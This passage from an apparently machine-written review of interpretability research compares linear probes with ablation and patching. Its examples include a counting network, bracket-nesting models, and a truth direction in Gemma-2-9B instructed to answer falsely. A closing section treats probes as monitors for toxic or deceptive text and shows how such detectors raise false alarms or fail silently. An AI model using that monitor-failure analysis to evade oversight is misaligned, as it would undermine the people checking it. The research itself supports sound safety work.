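| CLS | Final | High | Yes |

The middle-layer result for object tokens is the most surprising. Huang and Chang copied object A's token from an image containing objects A and B into an image containing only A. The patch did not add an object, since A was already there, yet the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. By the middle layers, A's token must have carried some information about the rest of its image.

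A probe still read the count poorly from such tokens, perhaps because it had to identify the exact number from 1 to 10, whereas the patch only had to move the answer from 1 towards 2. Other patches suggest that the information was incomplete. When the source image had four objects, patching its rectangle into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2. Adding one of the squares to the patch raised it to 3, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares raised it to 4. The probes may also have missed some information that was present, because they had only about 750 training images for vectors of 768 dimensions.

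The result for object tokens in the final layers follows partly from the network's design. After the last attention step, no information can move from an object token to CLS. The object tokens therefore cannot affect the answer, however accurately a probe can read the count from them, and probing alone would not show that they have no effect.

The network may still use the count in the middle-layer CLS token, despite the patching result. When Huang and Chang replaced that token with one from another image, later layers continued to add information from the original image's objects, which may have corrected the count. The patch shows that the middle-layer token was not sufficient to determine the answer. In an ordinary run, the token's count agrees with the information later layers add, and both may contribute to the answer.

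Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. But they studied only one network, and a network that counts objects in natural photographs might move the information at different depths.

### Where a probe is best and where a cut does most damage

*Refit the Probe* compares the two measurements layer by layer in language models fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested. At each layer, Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction and recorded the drop in accuracy. Layers are numbered from 0.

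| Model | Number of layers | Most accurate probe | Largest drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | Layer 11 (98.8%) | Layer 7 (30.2 ± 19.0 points) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Layer 22 (98.8%) | Layer 9 (21.2 ± 23.0 points) |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | Layer 23 (99.0%) | Layer 19 (46.3 ± 19.9 points) |

In all three, the probe was most accurate several layers after the one where ablation did the most damage. At layer 23 of Mamba, removing the direction lowered accuracy by less than one point.

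The exact layers are uncertain. The figures after ± are standard deviations over four training runs, and for Pythia-410M the standard deviation is larger than the average drop. The layer where probes are most accurate may also be only slightly better than many others, since probes could already read the nesting depth within the first few layers of Pythia-160M. On the parity task, ablation did too little damage at any layer to give a clear peak.

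If removing one direction at a late layer causes only a small drop, the model may still use the property there, because the property can remain readable after the removal. When Jiang copied the whole state at layer 22 of Mamba from one run into another, the second run's output moved about 98% of the way to the first run's. The late layers therefore held the information that determined the answer, even though removing a single direction near the end did little damage.

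After an ablation at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the altered activations pass through four more layers, each of which may process them abnormally. After an ablation at layer 11, only the output step remains. Part of the difference in the ablation's effect between layers may therefore come from how many later layers it can disrupt, rather than how much each layer depends on the property.

Different interventions can also identify different layers. Jiang cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues that compared causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to locate where a model recalls a fact, with edits that change the fact. The layer that causal tracing identified did not reliably predict the best layer to edit. The question of which layer uses a property may therefore have no single answer. A researcher who wants to edit a model should test edits at several layers, even after a successful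 patching experiment.

### When a probe's direction does control behaviour

In some experiments, moving activations along a probe's direction changed behaviour as predicted. In Canby and colleagues' tests, for example, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. This is stronger evidence of use than a general drop in accuracy, because damage to unrelated information is unlikely to cause such a specific mistake.

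Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark that found roughly linear representations of truth and tested them by intervening on the activations. In Tiwari and colleagues' own experiment with Gemma-2-9B, removing the probe's whole truth direction changed 18.1% of the answers, even though many of the SAE features most aligned with that direction had little effect.

The results suggest that the effect was related to truth rather than a general bias towards "False". Removing 16 shared features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model's factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 correct answers became wrong and 16 wrong ones became correct. At least 70 of the changes from "True" to "False" must therefore have been on true statements, although most of the statements the model called "True" were false. Removing a signal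 for truth would have this effect, while a general bias would have changed more answers about false statements.

The direction is far from a complete explanation, since removing it left more than 80% of the answers unchanged. Removing the features also did not make the model honest. The model, which had instructions to answer falsely, gave fewer correct answers after the ablation.

How researchers obtain a direction may also matter. Palit and colleagues used the difference between class averages for their circuits because earlier work had found that such directions affect a model's output more than those from logistic regression. That earlier finding fits Haufe's argument about decoder weights. It also fits Antverg and Belinkov's results, though their intervention favoured the difference between class averages.

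### Does a detector need to be causally relevant?

Some researchers use probes only to detect a property, for example to monitor a model for toxic or deceptive text. A probe can do this without reading anything the model uses. Palit and colleagues describe a model that reads a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continues with a harmless word such as "removed". A toxicity probe could correctly flag the quotation even if its toxicity had no effect on the next word.

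Treating that alarm as a prediction that the model was about to write something toxic would be a mistake. A probe needs to track whatever it is meant to identify, whether that is the content of a prompt or the model's future behaviour. Researchers can test either kind of probe by measuring its errors on new examples, without an ablation.

Such measurements can be sobering. At its best layer, the probe for false claims in Davide and Collovà flagged 18 of the 29 prompts on which Minerva had given a wrong answer, and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 prompts that contained only true claims. Suppose that we monitor 1,000 prompts, that the model is misled by a false claim in 50 of them, and that the rest contain only true claims. At these rates:

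- The probe flags 18/29 × 50 ≈ 31 of the misleading prompts and misses 19.
- It also flags 4/20 × 950 = 190 harmless prompts.
- Only 31 of its 221 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

The real rates could be quite different. With only 20 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 8% to 42%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the misleading prompts.

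Causal relevance would not fix these errors, because a feature that affects behaviour can be useless as a detector. In the opposite-direction pairs that Bal studied, the SAE feature did not activate when one of the two properties was present, so it could not detect that property. Adding a multiple of the same direction could still steer the network's output for that property.

Evidence that a model uses a signal matters more when conditions change. If the model needs the signal for its task, further training would tend to preserve it, although the format may change. A signal that no later layer needs could fade without making the model any worse, and a detector that relies on it would then fail without warning. Detectors based on used information should therefore last longer, though this is not guaranteed. An ablation on Jayabahu's ally trials could not have distinguished the true bit from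 the prescribed answer, whereas testing the probes on rival trials exposed the problem immediately.
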